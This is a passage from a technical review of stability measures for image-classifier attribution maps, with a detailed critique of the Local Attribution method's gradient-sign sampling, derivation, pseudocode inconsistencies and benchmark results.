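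They propose three relative scores with the same numerator, the percentage change in the map:

‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖,

where the division is entry by entry. The denominators differ:

| Score | Change in the map divided by | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | ‖(x − x′) / x‖ | The inputs |
| Relative representation stability | ‖(ℒ(x) − ℒ(x′)) / ℒ(x)‖, where ℒ is the output of a hidden layer | Access to the network's internals |
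| Relative output stability | ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h is the network's output before the final activation | The network's raw outputs |

Each score is the maximum over points with the same predicted class as the original image. A small constant, ε_min, replaces any denominator that falls below it. Despite the scores' names, a higher value means a less stable map.

Entry-by-entry division gives the most weight to the dimensions that the map ranks as least important. In the toy loss, the second gradient entry rises from 0.2 to 1.2, an increase of 500%, although the change is only 48% of the length of the whole map. The input score is also undefined at the toy point (0, 0, 0) because it divides by zero, and a black pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 causes the same problem. Adding a small constant avoids this, but the constant then affects the score.

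The output score can also become very large. If we treat the toy loss as the network's only output, the point (0.035, −0.1, 0) has exactly the same output, −0.002, as the starting point, while the map has moved by 1.0. The denominator is zero there, so ε_min alone determines the score. This is less likely for a classifier with a thousand class scores, since all of them would have to barely change. But a map that changes a lot can still get a good output score if the class scores also change a lot.

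Agarwal and colleagues tested the three scores on tabular datasets about credit risk, bail decisions and income. They took 100 test cases from each dataset and perturbed each case 50 times. SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations by the representation and output scores, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. For every method, the median input score was lower than the other two. All three scores share a numerator, so that gap comes from the denominators and isn't evidence that the explanations are stable.

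They also proved that the input score can't exceed the representation score multiplied by constants that depend on the network. On the income data, this bound was on average 233% above the measured value, so it is a poor substitute for measuring. The experiments included no images, where zeros and near-zeros are common in both the input and the map. For image classifiers, the argument for taking the network's behaviour into account is stronger than the evidence for these particular formulas.

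### Comparing order and appearance

Someone who looks at an attribution map mostly notices which regions stand out, so some testers compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each map value with its rank and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of dimension i and n is the number of dimensions. It equals 1 for identical rankings and is about 0 for unrelated ones. Multiplying a map by a constant has no effect on it.

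On the toy loss, swapping dimensions 2 and 3 lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5, so its average over the ball is 0.75. In a photograph, the many unimportant dimensions affect ρ more than the few important ones. Suppose the top tenth of the dimensions keep their order while the rest are shuffled at random. Then ρ is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, even though the dimensions a reader would look at have not changed order.

Top-k overlap avoids this by counting how many of the k highest-ranked dimensions the two maps share and dividing by k. It ignores order within the top k and everything below it, and the result can depend heavily on the choice of k. On the toy loss the overlap is always 100% for k = 1, averages 75% for k = 2, and returns to 100% for k = 3. The measure also doesn't account for which pixels are neighbours. If a thin highlighted edge moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap can drop sharply even though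 the two maps still look alike.

Structural similarity (SSIM) is more tolerant of such maps because it compares small windows instead of single values. Engineers designed it to measure how much a photograph has been degraded. For matching windows a and b,

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)),

where μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance, σ_ab the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Blank windows also score close to 1, which flatters sparse maps. If both maps are blank in 90% of the windows and have nothing in common in the rest, the average is still about 0.9. The result also depends on the window size and on how the tester rescales the maps before comparing them.

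All these measures need a reference point for what counts as low. Yeh and colleagues provide one for rank correlation. They compared maps from a trained ResNet-50 with maps from the same network after randomising its final layer, which turns features into class scores. The average correlation was 0.17 for signed gradient maps and 0.57 for absolute values. So if a stability test on absolute maps gives a correlation near 0.57, the maps agree no more than those from the trained and randomised networks did.

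### Choices that change the number

Taking absolute values can also hide a sign flip. At x₂ = 0.04 the toy gradient is (2, −0.2, −0.5), compared with (2, 0.2, −0.5) at the start. The signed maps are 0.4 apart, but the absolute maps are identical. Over the whole ball, taking absolute values lowers the average change from 0.5 to 0.36 but makes the ranking less stable. Dimensions 2 and 3 swap at 15% of points when ranked by signed value and at 50% when ranked by magnitude.

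Many methods multiply the gradient by the image before displaying the result. For handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for the plain gradient and 0.56 for the gradient multiplied by the image. The multiplication sets the explanation to zero at every black background pixel, so instability there no longer counts toward the score. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the tester wants to know about the background.

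Normalising the maps removes the dependence on the scale of the class scores. Yeh and colleagues scale each map to length 1 before comparing them, so the distance between two maps can't exceed 2, and two maps at right angles are 1.41 apart. Their ImageNet score of 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the image corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.33, which is very little agreement. Normalising also hides changes in a map's overall size, so a gradient that doubles in every dimension gets a score of zero.

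The settings can be hard to follow even within one paper. Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 0.56 in their main results but 2.32 in an appendix table, for the same type of map on the same digits. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the appendix must use a different normalisation or norm.

Software libraries implement further variants under the same name. Captum, the library that Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe, has long used a radius of 0.02 and ten draws by default, and divides the change by the length of the original map. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations that Sarpong and Commey recommend as a reference implementation, has used 200 draws with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction, and divides the change by the length of the image. These defaults can change between releases, so a tester should check them in the installed version.

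Martino and Tschiatschek's radius and number of draws match Captum's defaults. They scaled each map to length 1, then divided the change in the map by the length of the perturbation. They call the result max-sensitivity and cite Yeh and colleagues for it, but the division makes it a local Lipschitz estimate. The last column of the table shows the value of each version for the toy loss, using the true maximum over the ball of radius 0.1.

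| Version of max-sensitivity | Radius | Draws | Scaling | Toy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any | None | None | 1.0 |
| Experiments of Yeh and colleagues | 0.1 | 50 | Maps scaled to length 1 | 0.46 |
| Captum default | 0.02 | 10 | Divided by length of original map | 0.48 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | 0.02 | 10 | Maps scaled to length 1, then divided by length of perturbation | 4.8 |
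| Quantus default | 0.2 | 200 | Divided by length of image | Undefined |

The toy image is all zeros, so the Quantus version would divide by zero. The other four numbers measure the same behaviour but differ by a factor of about ten.

Dividing by the perturbation also makes the score depend on image size. Martino and Tschiatschek measured integrated gradients on 64 images per network and found a median score of 0.0833 for ResNet-18 and 0.0381 for Inception-v3. With a radius of 0.02, a typical perturbation has length 4.48 for ResNet-18, which normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and 5.98 for Inception-v3, which normally takes 299 by 299. Multiplying the scores by these lengths gives changes of about 0.37 for ResNet-18 and 0.23 for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 still has the more stable maps, but the ratio between the two networks falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

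Comparisons between methods on the same network are safer because these factors cancel. Martino and Tschiatschek's proposed method had a lower median than integrated gradients on two of six networks and a higher one on the other four. On VGG-19, the medians were 0.0665 and 0.0678, but half the interquartile range across images was about 0.01 for each method, so the ranking there means very little. Martino and Tschiatschek used medians because a few difficult images can dominate an average of maxima.

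Some explanation methods are random, so running them twice on the same image gives two different maps. Yeh and colleagues left one such method, KernelSHAP, out of their ImageNet results because it produced only noise at that image size. A stability score for it would have measured the method's own sampling error. A simple check is to explain the unaltered image several times and report how much the map changes. The score for altered images should be well above that level before anyone attributes it to the network.

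### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. They ask researchers, among other things, to state whether they display signed, absolute or normalised values, to give the number of samples and the random seeds, and to report at least one measure of stability alongside one of faithfulness. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and it isn't detailed enough to make a stability score repeatable. One of its worked examples gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, but omits the norm, the number of draws and the scaling.

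Martino and Tschiatschek's median for the same method, type of network and radius is 0.0917. If the 0.18 is also a change per unit of perturbation, the map in the example is about twice as unstable. If it is a plain distance between maps of length 1, the figure to compare it with is 0.0917 × 4.48 = 0.41, and the map is less than half as unstable. To prevent this kind of confusion, a report needs to include:

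1. The network, its preprocessing and the quantity being explained, such as a class score, a probability or the loss, and whether the class stays fixed at every point.
2. The attribution method with all its settings, including any reference image, number of integration steps and source of randomness.
3. The norm, the radius and the pixel scale to which the radius applies, with the rules for clipping and for points that change class. If the tester discards such points, the share discarded belongs here.
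4. The way the points were drawn, how many there were and the random seed.
5. Everything done to the map before comparison, such as multiplying by the image, combining colour channels, taking absolute values or normalising.
6. The full formula, including the norm used for maps, any denominator and the constants that prevent division by zero.
7. The number of images, how the tester chose them, and whether the published figure is a mean or a median across them, with a measure of spread.
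8. The name and version of the software.

It also helps to publish the individual distances. Ten draws on each of 64 images give only 640 numbers, from which anyone can compute the average, the maximum or the share of draws above a tolerance they choose.

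## Building the points step by step from gradient signs

Local Attribution (LA), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, uses the network's gradients to choose points near the image instead of drawing them at random. It computes the gradient at one point, keeps only the sign of each entry, and uses those signs to place the next point. LA is an attribution method, so it produces a map, not a stability score. But because all its points lie near the image, a tester can compare the explanation maps at those points, just as with random ones.

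### Why stay close to the image

LA builds on a family of methods that explain a prediction by attacking it. Integrated gradients needs a reference image, and its attribution map depends on which one the user picks. Attack-based methods don't require the user to pick one. They start at the image being explained, follow the gradients until the predicted class changes, and add up the gradients along the way.

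*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) introduces adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which picks a class other than the predicted one and descends towards it. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, AGI accumulates gradients at every step and stops when it finds an adversarial example or reaches a step limit. The path bends because its direction changes with the gradient.

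MFABA also collects gradients on the way to the decision boundary. Its attack repeats small FGSM steps, and its derivation keeps the second-order term of the loss. *MFABA* (2023) claims the method is more than 100 times as fast as the best earlier one. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software framework for attribution, reports that MFABA explained 8.83 images per second on ResNet-50 and AGI explained 0.06, which fits the claim. The two papers share authors, so this is not an independent check.

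AttEXplore uses transferable attacks, which are designed to fool other networks as well as the one that supplies the gradients. It changes the image's frequency content (its mix of coarse and fine detail) to imitate changes to the network's parameters. Its paths are more varied than those of AGI or MFABA, but they also lead away from the image.

Zhu and colleagues argue that all three methods move too far from the original image. They call a point out of distribution if the network's decision there differs from its decision on the original image, and in one of their examples, two or more attack steps are enough to change the decision. They object to integrated gradients on similar grounds. If an input has the values (6, 8, 6, 10) and the reference is all zeros, the midpoint is (3, 4, 3, 5). They think a network would almost never encounter that input, so we can learn little about the original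 from the gradient there.

They also argue that we can't judge minor features once the major ones are gone. If we remove the cat from a photograph, it is hard to say which part of the remaining background matters more for the class "cat". We don't know which features are major before we have the explanation, so it is safer to keep every input value close to its original value.

The definition of "out of distribution" is odd, because the term normally means that an input is unlike the training data. Here, an ordinary photograph of a dog is out of distribution whenever we're explaining a cat. A dimmed copy of the cat picture may keep its class and count as in distribution, even if no training image looks like it. The argument works better without the term, since the point is that once the network predicts another class, its gradients relate to a different decision.

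Staying local also means that LA misses any effect that has already levelled off near the image. At x = 2, on the flat part of the one-unit ReLU network, LA gives the input a score of zero for any radius below 1, whereas integrated gradients, starting from 0, gives it the full change of 1.

### The box and the derivation

LA's neighbourhood is an l-infinity ball with a separate radius for each dimension:

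|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i, where ε_i = x_i / s.

The radius grows with brightness, and s sets the size of the box. With s = 20, each value may move by up to 5%. The derivation also needs a box half this size, with radius h_i = ε_i/2.

Zhu and colleagues want to score each dimension by the change in loss that it causes inside the box. For a point x̃ drawn from the half-size box, the first-order approximation is

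L(x̃) − L(x) ≈ (x̃ − x) · ∇L(x).

If the points are spread symmetrically around x, this averages to zero, because for every draw there is an equally likely one on the opposite side. Drawing points is therefore not enough by itself. They add a second move, from x̃ to a further point x̂:

L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ (x̃ − x) · ∇L(x) + (x̂ − x̃) · ∇L(x̃).

The first term again averages to zero. The second defines the score for dimension i:

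LA_i = average of (x̂_i − x̃_i) · ∂L(x̃)/∂x_i.

For the second move they use an FGSM step of size h_i, so x̂_i − x̃_i = h_i · sgn(∂L(x̃)/∂x_i). Because x̃ is at most h_i away from the image and the step adds at most h_i more, x̂ stays in the full box. The product of a number and its own sign is its absolute value, which leaves

LA_i = h_i × the average of |∂L(x̃)/∂x_i|.

So the score is the average absolute gradient over the half-size box, multiplied by the half-radius. The FGSM step is a natural choice because, to first order, it raises the loss most. *ABE* also calls it fair because it moves every dimension by the same amount. LA's own radius rule is not fair in this sense, since it lets bright values move further than dark ones.

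### The update rule

Up to here x̃ could be a random draw. LA replaces the random draws with a sequence. It starts at x^(0) = x and repeats

x^(k) = x + h · sgn(∇L(x^(k−1))),

with the multiplication done separately in each dimension. The signs come from the previous point, but the step always starts from the original image. At each step LA also adds to the map, and after N steps the total for dimension i is

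A_i = h_i Σ |∂L(x^(k−1))/∂x_i|, summed over k = 1, …, N.

Zhu and colleagues call this part of the method untargeted because it raises the loss of the original class without aiming at any other class. The algorithm sums the terms instead of averaging them, which multiplies the map by N but does not change the ranking.

Under this rule, if no gradient entry is zero, every dimension moves by exactly h_i, so each new point is a corner of the half-size box. If an entry is zero, its dimension keeps its original value for that step. The point x̂ from the derivation never appears, and LA computes no gradients in the outer half of its box.

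Successive corners differ only in the dimensions where the gradient sign has flipped, and there the value moves from one side of the half-size box to the other. If the half-radius h is the same in every dimension, every corner is at a Euclidean distance of h√d from the image. When a share f of the signs flips, the distance between successive corners is 2√f × h√d. If 1% of the signs flip, successive corners are 0.2 times as far from each other as they are from the image. If 25% flip, the two distances are equal.

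Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives the same points if it works in the half-size box with a step of 2h or more. From any corner, a step that large moves each dimension either across the box or further into the wall it is already on, and the projection then puts it exactly on a wall. A normal PGD attack uses much smaller steps so that it can settle near a maximum of the loss, whereas LA's points always land in corners.

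The sequence is deterministic, so running it twice gives the same points, except where a gradient entry is so close to zero that rounding decides its sign. Each corner depends only on the one before it, so once a corner recurs, the sequence repeats from there. If no sign flips, the point stops moving.

For a quadratic loss we can say exactly how the sequence ends. Let g be the gradient at the image and H the Hessian, and for two displacements a and b from the image define

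Q(a, b) = g·a + g·b + a·Hb.

The gradient at displacement b is g + Hb, so the rule's next corner is the displacement a within the half-size box that makes Q(a, b) largest. Q can't fall from one pair of successive points to the next, and a box has finitely many corners, so Q eventually stops rising. If no gradient entry is zero, it stops only when the next corner is the same as the one two steps before it. From then on, the sequence either stays at one corner or alternates between two. Deep networks aren't quadratic, and longer cycles are possible, but this behavior is a reasonable first guess over a small box. If it holds, twenty steps may contain only a few different points.

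### Four steps on the toy loss

The toy loss 2x₁ − 5(x₂ − 0.02)² − 0.5x₃ shows the alternation. The example starts at (0, 0, 0), where LA's radius rule would allow no movement, so we set the half-radius to 0.1 in every dimension.

| Step | Gradient computed at | Gradient | Next point | Totals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0.2, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.20, 0.02, 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (2, −0.8, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 |
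| 3 | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (2, 1.2, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.60, 0.22, 0.15 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (2, −0.8, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 |

Dimensions 1 and 3 never flip, so they stay at the same wall. Dimension 2 flips at every step, and its total grows alternately by 0.08 and 0.12. After one step, the ranking is the same as in the plain gradient map, with dimension 3 ahead of dimension 2. After two steps the two are tied, and from the third step on dimension 2 is ahead.

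By LA's own formula, dimension 2 is barely more important than dimension 3 in this neighbourhood. Its average absolute slope over the half-size box is 0.52 under uniform draws, against 0.5 for dimension 3. LA's four steps give dimension 2 an average of 0.75, and with more steps the average approaches 1.0. LA overestimates the slope because after the first step it samples only at the two walls, where this dimension is steepest. It takes no samples around x₂ = 0.02, where the slope is close to zero.

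These points are better suited to finding large changes. The map at each corner differs from the original map by 1.0, the largest change anywhere in the half-size box, and the method finds it on the first step. Its tendency to pick corners therefore distorts the average but helps the search for the maximum, at least on a loss as simple as this one.

### Steps towards other classes

Zhu and colleagues worry that untargeted steps neglect most of the classes. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, each class score's gradient has a weight equal to that class's probability p, or to p − 1 for the class whose loss we compute. Suppose a network gives three classes, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04:

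| Loss computed for | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the predicted class | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.94 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | −0.96 |

B and C have small weights in the untargeted gradient, so LA repeats the procedure with the losses of other classes, in descending order of probability. In each of these runs, the chosen class has a weight close to −1.

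The argument is weaker for the strongest rivals than for the rest. The weights in each row add up to zero, so in the untargeted gradient the other classes together count exactly as much as A does. B alone has 60% of A's weight, so it is not neglected. The untargeted weights are all small, but this doesn't affect where the points go, because the sign step discards size. A class with a probability of 0.0001, however, has almost no influence on the untargeted steps, and only a targeted run will bring it in. Including such a class helps to explain why the network chose "cat" over something as unlikely as "teapot", but it is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know why the network chose "cat" over "lynx".

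The published descriptions of the targeted step contradict each other. The formula in the main text, Equation 7, subtracts the sign of the gradient:

u(x̃) = x̃ − h · sgn(∇L_t(x̃)),

where L_t is the loss for the target class t. This lowers the loss for t and moves the point towards that class, as one would expect of a targeted attack. The paper's proof that the points stay in the box subtracts as well. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode, adds the same quantity and so moves the point away from t.

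With two classes, A and B, let m be the score of A minus the score of B. The loss for A has the gradient −(1 − p_A)∇m and the loss for B has the gradient p_A∇m, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. If we follow Equation 7, the first targeted step lands on the same corner as the first untargeted one and adds no new point, but if we follow Algorithm 1, it lands on the opposite corner. With more classes, the corners no longer match as closely, but the choice of sign still determines which part of the box LA explores.

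The pseudocode line that updates the map also can't be right as printed, because it evaluates the loss at the untargeted point but differentiates with respect to the targeted one. If we put the targeted point in both places, the line subtracts h_i · |∂L_t/∂x_i| from the score. In the earlier two-class network with p_A = 0.95, if the steps are too small to change the probabilities much, an untargeted step adds 0.05 · h_i · |∂m/∂x_i| to the score of dimension i, and a targeted step subtracts 0.95 · h_i · |∂m/∂x_i|. The sum is negative, and with equal half-radii it is most negative for the dimensions to which the decision is most sensitive. A map that ranks high scores as important would then put the most sensitive dimensions last.

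A map that ranked pixels in reverse order of importance would do badly in tests that insert the most important pixels first, but LA does well in them. The code behind the published results therefore probably differs from this reading of the pseudocode. It may use the opposite sign, absolute values or a different loss. Zhu and colleagues released their code, which is worth checking before relying on the printed algorithm for the targeted steps. The untargeted steps don't have this problem because the main text, the proof and the pseudocode agree on them.

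### One letter for two settings

The radius rule divides by s to set the size of the box, and Algorithm 1 lists the same s as the number of target classes. Nothing in the derivation connects these two choices. If one variable in a program is used for both, raising s from 10 to 20 halves the box and doubles the number of targeted runs, so we can't tell from an experiment that varies s which change made the difference. Zhu and colleagues promise an ablation on the number of classes, but the closest they report varies s.

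They used s = 20 in all their experiments. They also state that the local exploration space had a range of "1 pixel", which may mean one grey level. Under the radius rule, s = 20 allows a white value of 255 to move by 12.75 grey levels. If "1 pixel" does mean one grey level, the two statements describe boxes whose widths differ by a factor of almost 13 for white values.

The difference matters for the rationale of staying local. LA limits the size of a change but doesn't check the predicted class. Its first point is an FGSM example, and Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with an FGSM step of about one grey level. With s = 20 under the radius rule, LA's half-size step exceeds one grey level for every value above about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first point could therefore be out of distribution by the paper's definition. With a range of one grey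 level, the step would be half a grey level and the risk much smaller. In either case, staying inside the box doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

### Zeros, negative values and brightness

Zhu and colleagues justify a radius proportional to x_i by assuming that large values usually go with strong activation and low sensitivity to change, and so need a larger radius. A proportional radius is zero wherever x_i is zero. LA multiplies the accumulated gradient by the half-radius, so these inputs also score zero. If a network recognises a black letter on white paper by its black strokes, the map would be zero on those strokes.

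Negative values cause a worse problem. In standardised inputs, every value below its channel's average is negative, so the rule gives it a negative radius and no point satisfies |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i. A program that applies the update anyway will still produce numbers, but in the affected dimensions it steps in the direction that lowers the loss and adds a negative amount to the map. Dark parts of the photograph would get negative scores and bright parts positive ones, for no reason connected with the network's decision. Computing the radius on the original scale from 0 to 1, before standardising, avoids this, as does using a constant radius.

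The rule also influences the map in a less obvious way. If we write the half-radius out, the untargeted total becomes

A_i = (x_i / 2s) Σ |∂L(x^(k−1))/∂x_i|.

After a single step, this is the absolute value of the gradient-times-image map, scaled by a constant. Later steps replace the gradient with a sum, but the factor x_i remains. In the paper's ablation, the linear radius outperforms a constant one, but some of the gain could come from multiplying by the image rather than from a better choice of neighbourhood. Sampling with one radius rule and multiplying by another would separate the two effects.

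### What a sign flip shows

Zhu and colleagues reason that if the sign of the gradient in some dimension changes within the box, that dimension is sensitive and needs more exploration. If the sign stays the same, gradient-sign sampling can leave that dimension unchanged, which gives it less space to search than random sampling.

The half about flips is mostly sound. In a smooth network, a flip between two points means that the gradient entry passes through zero somewhere on the line between them. In a ReLU network, it may jump over zero instead. Either way, a small increase in this input value raises the network's output at one point and lowers it at the other, and a signed map would show the change. But the change can be tiny, such as from 0.001 to −0.001, and the gradient for a photograph may have thousands of unimportant entries near zero that flip this way. A raw count gives each of these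 flips the same weight as a change from 2 to −2.

A flip in a dimension's gradient sign also doesn't show that moving that dimension caused it, because many dimensions can move at once. The first step moves every dimension, and each later step, from one corner to the next, moves all the dimensions whose signs flipped. The gradient for one pixel in a cat's ear may change sign because the values around it have changed, even if moving that pixel alone would not flip the sign.

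The other half of the argument fails because a gradient can change size without changing sign. For example, adding the term 1.1x₄ − 4.5x₄² to the toy loss gives it a fourth dimension with slope 1.1 − 9x₄. This slope falls tenfold, from 2.0 at one wall of the half-size box to 0.2 at the other, but stays positive. LA measures a slope of 1.1 at the image, moves x₄ to 0.1, and then measures 0.2 at every later step. Its total after four steps is 0.1 × (1.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.17, which is less than the 0.20 of dimension 3. Yet the average slope of dimension 4 over the box is 1.1, more than twice that of dimension 3.

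If the slope rose with x₄ instead, as 1.1 + 9x₄, LA would measure a slope of 2.0 at every later step and overestimate the dimension. Where the sign never flips, LA samples only the side on which the loss is higher, so it systematically underestimates dimensions whose effect levels off on that side. More steps don't help, because the point never moves to the other side.

### Where the derivation breaks

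The same one-sidedness undermines the derivation. The first-order term (x̃ − x) · ∇L(x) averages to zero only if the points x̃ are spread symmetrically around the image, but LA picks its points to raise the loss. At the first corner, the term is as large as the half-size box allows, which is 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 on the toy loss.

Over the four points in the table, the loss at x̂, one half-size step further on, is on average 0.43 higher than the loss at the image. LA's scores are supposed to add up to this change, but their average total is 1.3/4 = 0.325. The derivation drops a term that averages 0.19, more than half of what it keeps. Curvature, which a first-order formula ignores, reduces the change by about 0.09 and accounts for the rest of the difference.

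Uniform draws would satisfy the symmetry assumption but wouldn't make the formula exact. With uniform draws, the toy scores add up to 0.302, while the true average change is 0.235, and the whole gap is due to curvature. A fix that takes less computation would be to compute the gradient at each corner and at its mirror image on the opposite side of the photograph. The first-order terms of each pair cancel exactly. For dimension 4, the two sides have slopes of 0.2 and 2.0, whose average is the correct 1.1. This method doubles the number of gradients to compute and doesn't remove the bias towards corners, so dimension 2 would still come out at about 1.0 instead of 0.52.

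The paper also uses the formula to prove that LA satisfies the sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero score for any input value whose change affects the output. The proof is that if the loss changes, the scores must have a non-zero sum. Even if the formula were exact, this would guarantee only that some dimension has a non-zero score, and that dimension might not be the one that caused the change.

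The toy loss gives a counterexample when x₂ starts at 0.02, exactly at the peak. The gradient entry for x₂ is zero there, so its sign is zero and x₂ never moves. LA gives x₂ a score of 0, although moving it by 0.1 changes the loss by 0.05. If x₂ starts 0.0001 higher, its gradient entry at the first step is only −0.001, but the sign of that entry sends x₂ to the wall, and after four steps the score is 0.30. Gradient entries of exactly zero should be uncommon in a real photograph outside flat regions like that of the one-unit network. Still, LA's map can jump after a tiny change in the input, so it needs a stability test as much as any other.

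LA's inventors also prove that it satisfies the other axiom, implementation invariance, which requires the same map for two networks that compute the same function. This claim is better supported, because LA uses only gradients, which depend only on the function.

*ABE* makes a more cautious claim about completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference in output between a reference and the image. It lists LA among the methods that have this property only locally. Path methods come close to completeness because each small step begins where the last one ended, so the changes in output add up. LA goes back to the image after every step, so its steps don't form a path. In the toy example, the totals add up to 1.3, but no point in the half-size box has a loss more than 0.252 above the original. The map can rank the dimensions, but its numbers aren't shares of any particular change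 in the loss.

### Cost and reuse in a stability test

LA computes about (s + 1) × N gradients per image, N for the untargeted steps and N for each of the s target classes. Zhu and colleagues used 20 steps for three networks and 30 for MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. With 20 target classes, that makes 420 or 630 gradients per image, compared with one for a plain gradient map. The untargeted steps account for less than 5% of them.

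LA is correspondingly slow. *ABE* by Zhu and colleagues reports speeds of 0.01 to 0.04 images per second on five image classifiers, so one explanation takes roughly 25 to 100 seconds and 1,000 take about 7 to 28 hours. LA was the slowest of fifteen methods on four of the classifiers and tied for slowest on the fifth. The paper also lists efficient computation among LA's advantages, but its timings don't support this.

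A stability test can do without the expensive part. The untargeted points need only one gradient each, which is the same price as a random draw, and a tester who wants gradient maps can use that gradient as the map if the map is a gradient of the loss. The procedure is:

1. Choose a constant half-radius h on the scale from 0 to 1, and compute the gradient at the image.
2. Move every value by h in the direction of its gradient sign, always starting from the original image, and clip any value that leaves the valid range.
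3. Compute the gradient at the new point. Save it with its signs intact, together with the predicted class.
4. Compare the new signs with those from all earlier points. If the same set of signs has occurred before, stop, because the sequence has begun to repeat.
5. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

Storing the signs takes only about 19 kilobytes per point, at one bit for each of 150,528 dimensions. LA itself has no such stopping rule. On the toy loss, a run of 20 steps would compute the gradient once at the image, ten times at one corner and nine times at the other, so three gradients would have given the same information.

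A tester who uses these points should report how many were distinct, since the number of steps can be much larger. The bounds on the failure rate from random sampling don't apply here, because they assume independent draws from a known distribution. Even if twenty corners chosen by the gradient all pass, or all fail, we can't infer what share of the ball behaves the same way.

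## Judging whether gradient-sign sampling works

Nobody knows how much each colour value in a photograph matters to a deep network, so researchers judge attribution maps indirectly. Zhu and colleagues judged LA by two widely used measures, the insertion score and the deletion score. Both track the network's confidence in the original class as parts of the photograph are added or removed in the order given by the map.

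### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion starts from a blank image, such as an all-black one. The tester restores the photograph's values step by step, beginning with those that the map ranks highest, and records the class probability p after each step. Deletion starts from the photograph and replaces the highest-ranked values first with the blank fill. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both scores as averages over n steps:

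insertion = (1/n) Σ_k p(blank image with the top k values restored),

deletion = (1/n) Σ_k p(photograph with the top k values blanked).

A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Suppose we restore a photograph in four steps. If the map ranks the useful parts first, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an insertion score of 0.725. If it ranks them last, they might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.325.

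Both scores use the order of the values, not their size. They also depend on how confident the network is about intact photographs, so comparing methods makes sense only on the same network.

### What LA scored

Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet and explained how four networks classified them, using 20 sampling steps (30 for MaxViT-T) and s = 20. They compared LA with eleven other methods: the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and three variants of it, DeepLIFT, and four methods that use adversarial examples, including AGI and AttEXplore.

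| Network | LA insertion | Best rival's insertion | LA deletion | SmoothGrad deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.544 | 0.443 (AttEXplore) | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.520 | 0.415 (AGI) | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| VGG16 | 0.421 | 0.329 (AGI) | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.671 | 0.521 (AGI) | 0.233 | 0.163 |

The paper gives no standard errors, but LA's lead on insertion is unlikely to be due to chance. Two methods' scores on any one photograph differ by at most 1, so the standard error of the average difference over 1,000 photographs is at most about 0.032. The smallest gap in the table is 0.092, almost three times that limit.

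LA does much worse on deletion. SmoothGrad and Guided IG (a variant of integrated gradients that adapts its path to the network) both beat it on all four networks. On ResNet-50 and VGG16, five of the eleven other methods have lower deletion scores than LA.

The paper's headline figures obscure this. Zhu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 38.21% in insertion and 11.52% in deletion over "other state-of-the-art methods". Averaging over AGI and AttEXplore alone gives exactly these figures. Across all eleven competing methods, they report an average deletion advantage of 0.029, but most of it comes from expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients with deletion scores between 0.22 and 0.56. Without that method, the advantage shrinks to 0.006.

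But SmoothGrad's insertion scores are far lower than LA's (0.19 against 0.54 on Inception-v3), so which method gives the better map depends on which score one trusts.

### What the ablations isolate

Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of LA one at a time. On every network, a radius proportional to each value gave higher insertion and lower deletion scores than a constant radius. Untargeted steps gave higher insertion scores than targeted ones, with similar deletion scores. So the targeted steps, which take most of LA's computation, are the weaker part, though the comparison doesn't show how much they add when combined with untargeted ones.

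On Inception-v3, taking more steps raised the insertion score until it levelled off, but it also raised the deletion score, where lower is better. On the same network, the insertion score was highest at s = 10, and the deletion score rose with s. The main experiments used s = 20, which did worse than s = 10 on both measures, so s was not chosen to make the main results look better. But s = 10 also lets each value move twice as far, which fits poorly with the argument that attribution should stay close to the image.

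None of these experiments isolates the effect of gradient-sign sampling. LA differs from the other methods in its neighbourhood, its restarts from the original image, its multiplication by brightness, its targeted runs and its number of gradients, and any of these could account for its lead. The obvious control is to replace LA's points with the same number of uniform draws from the half-size box and leave everything else unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues did not run it. They also did not measure how much LA's map changes when the photograph changes slightly, so their results don't show whether the maps are stable.

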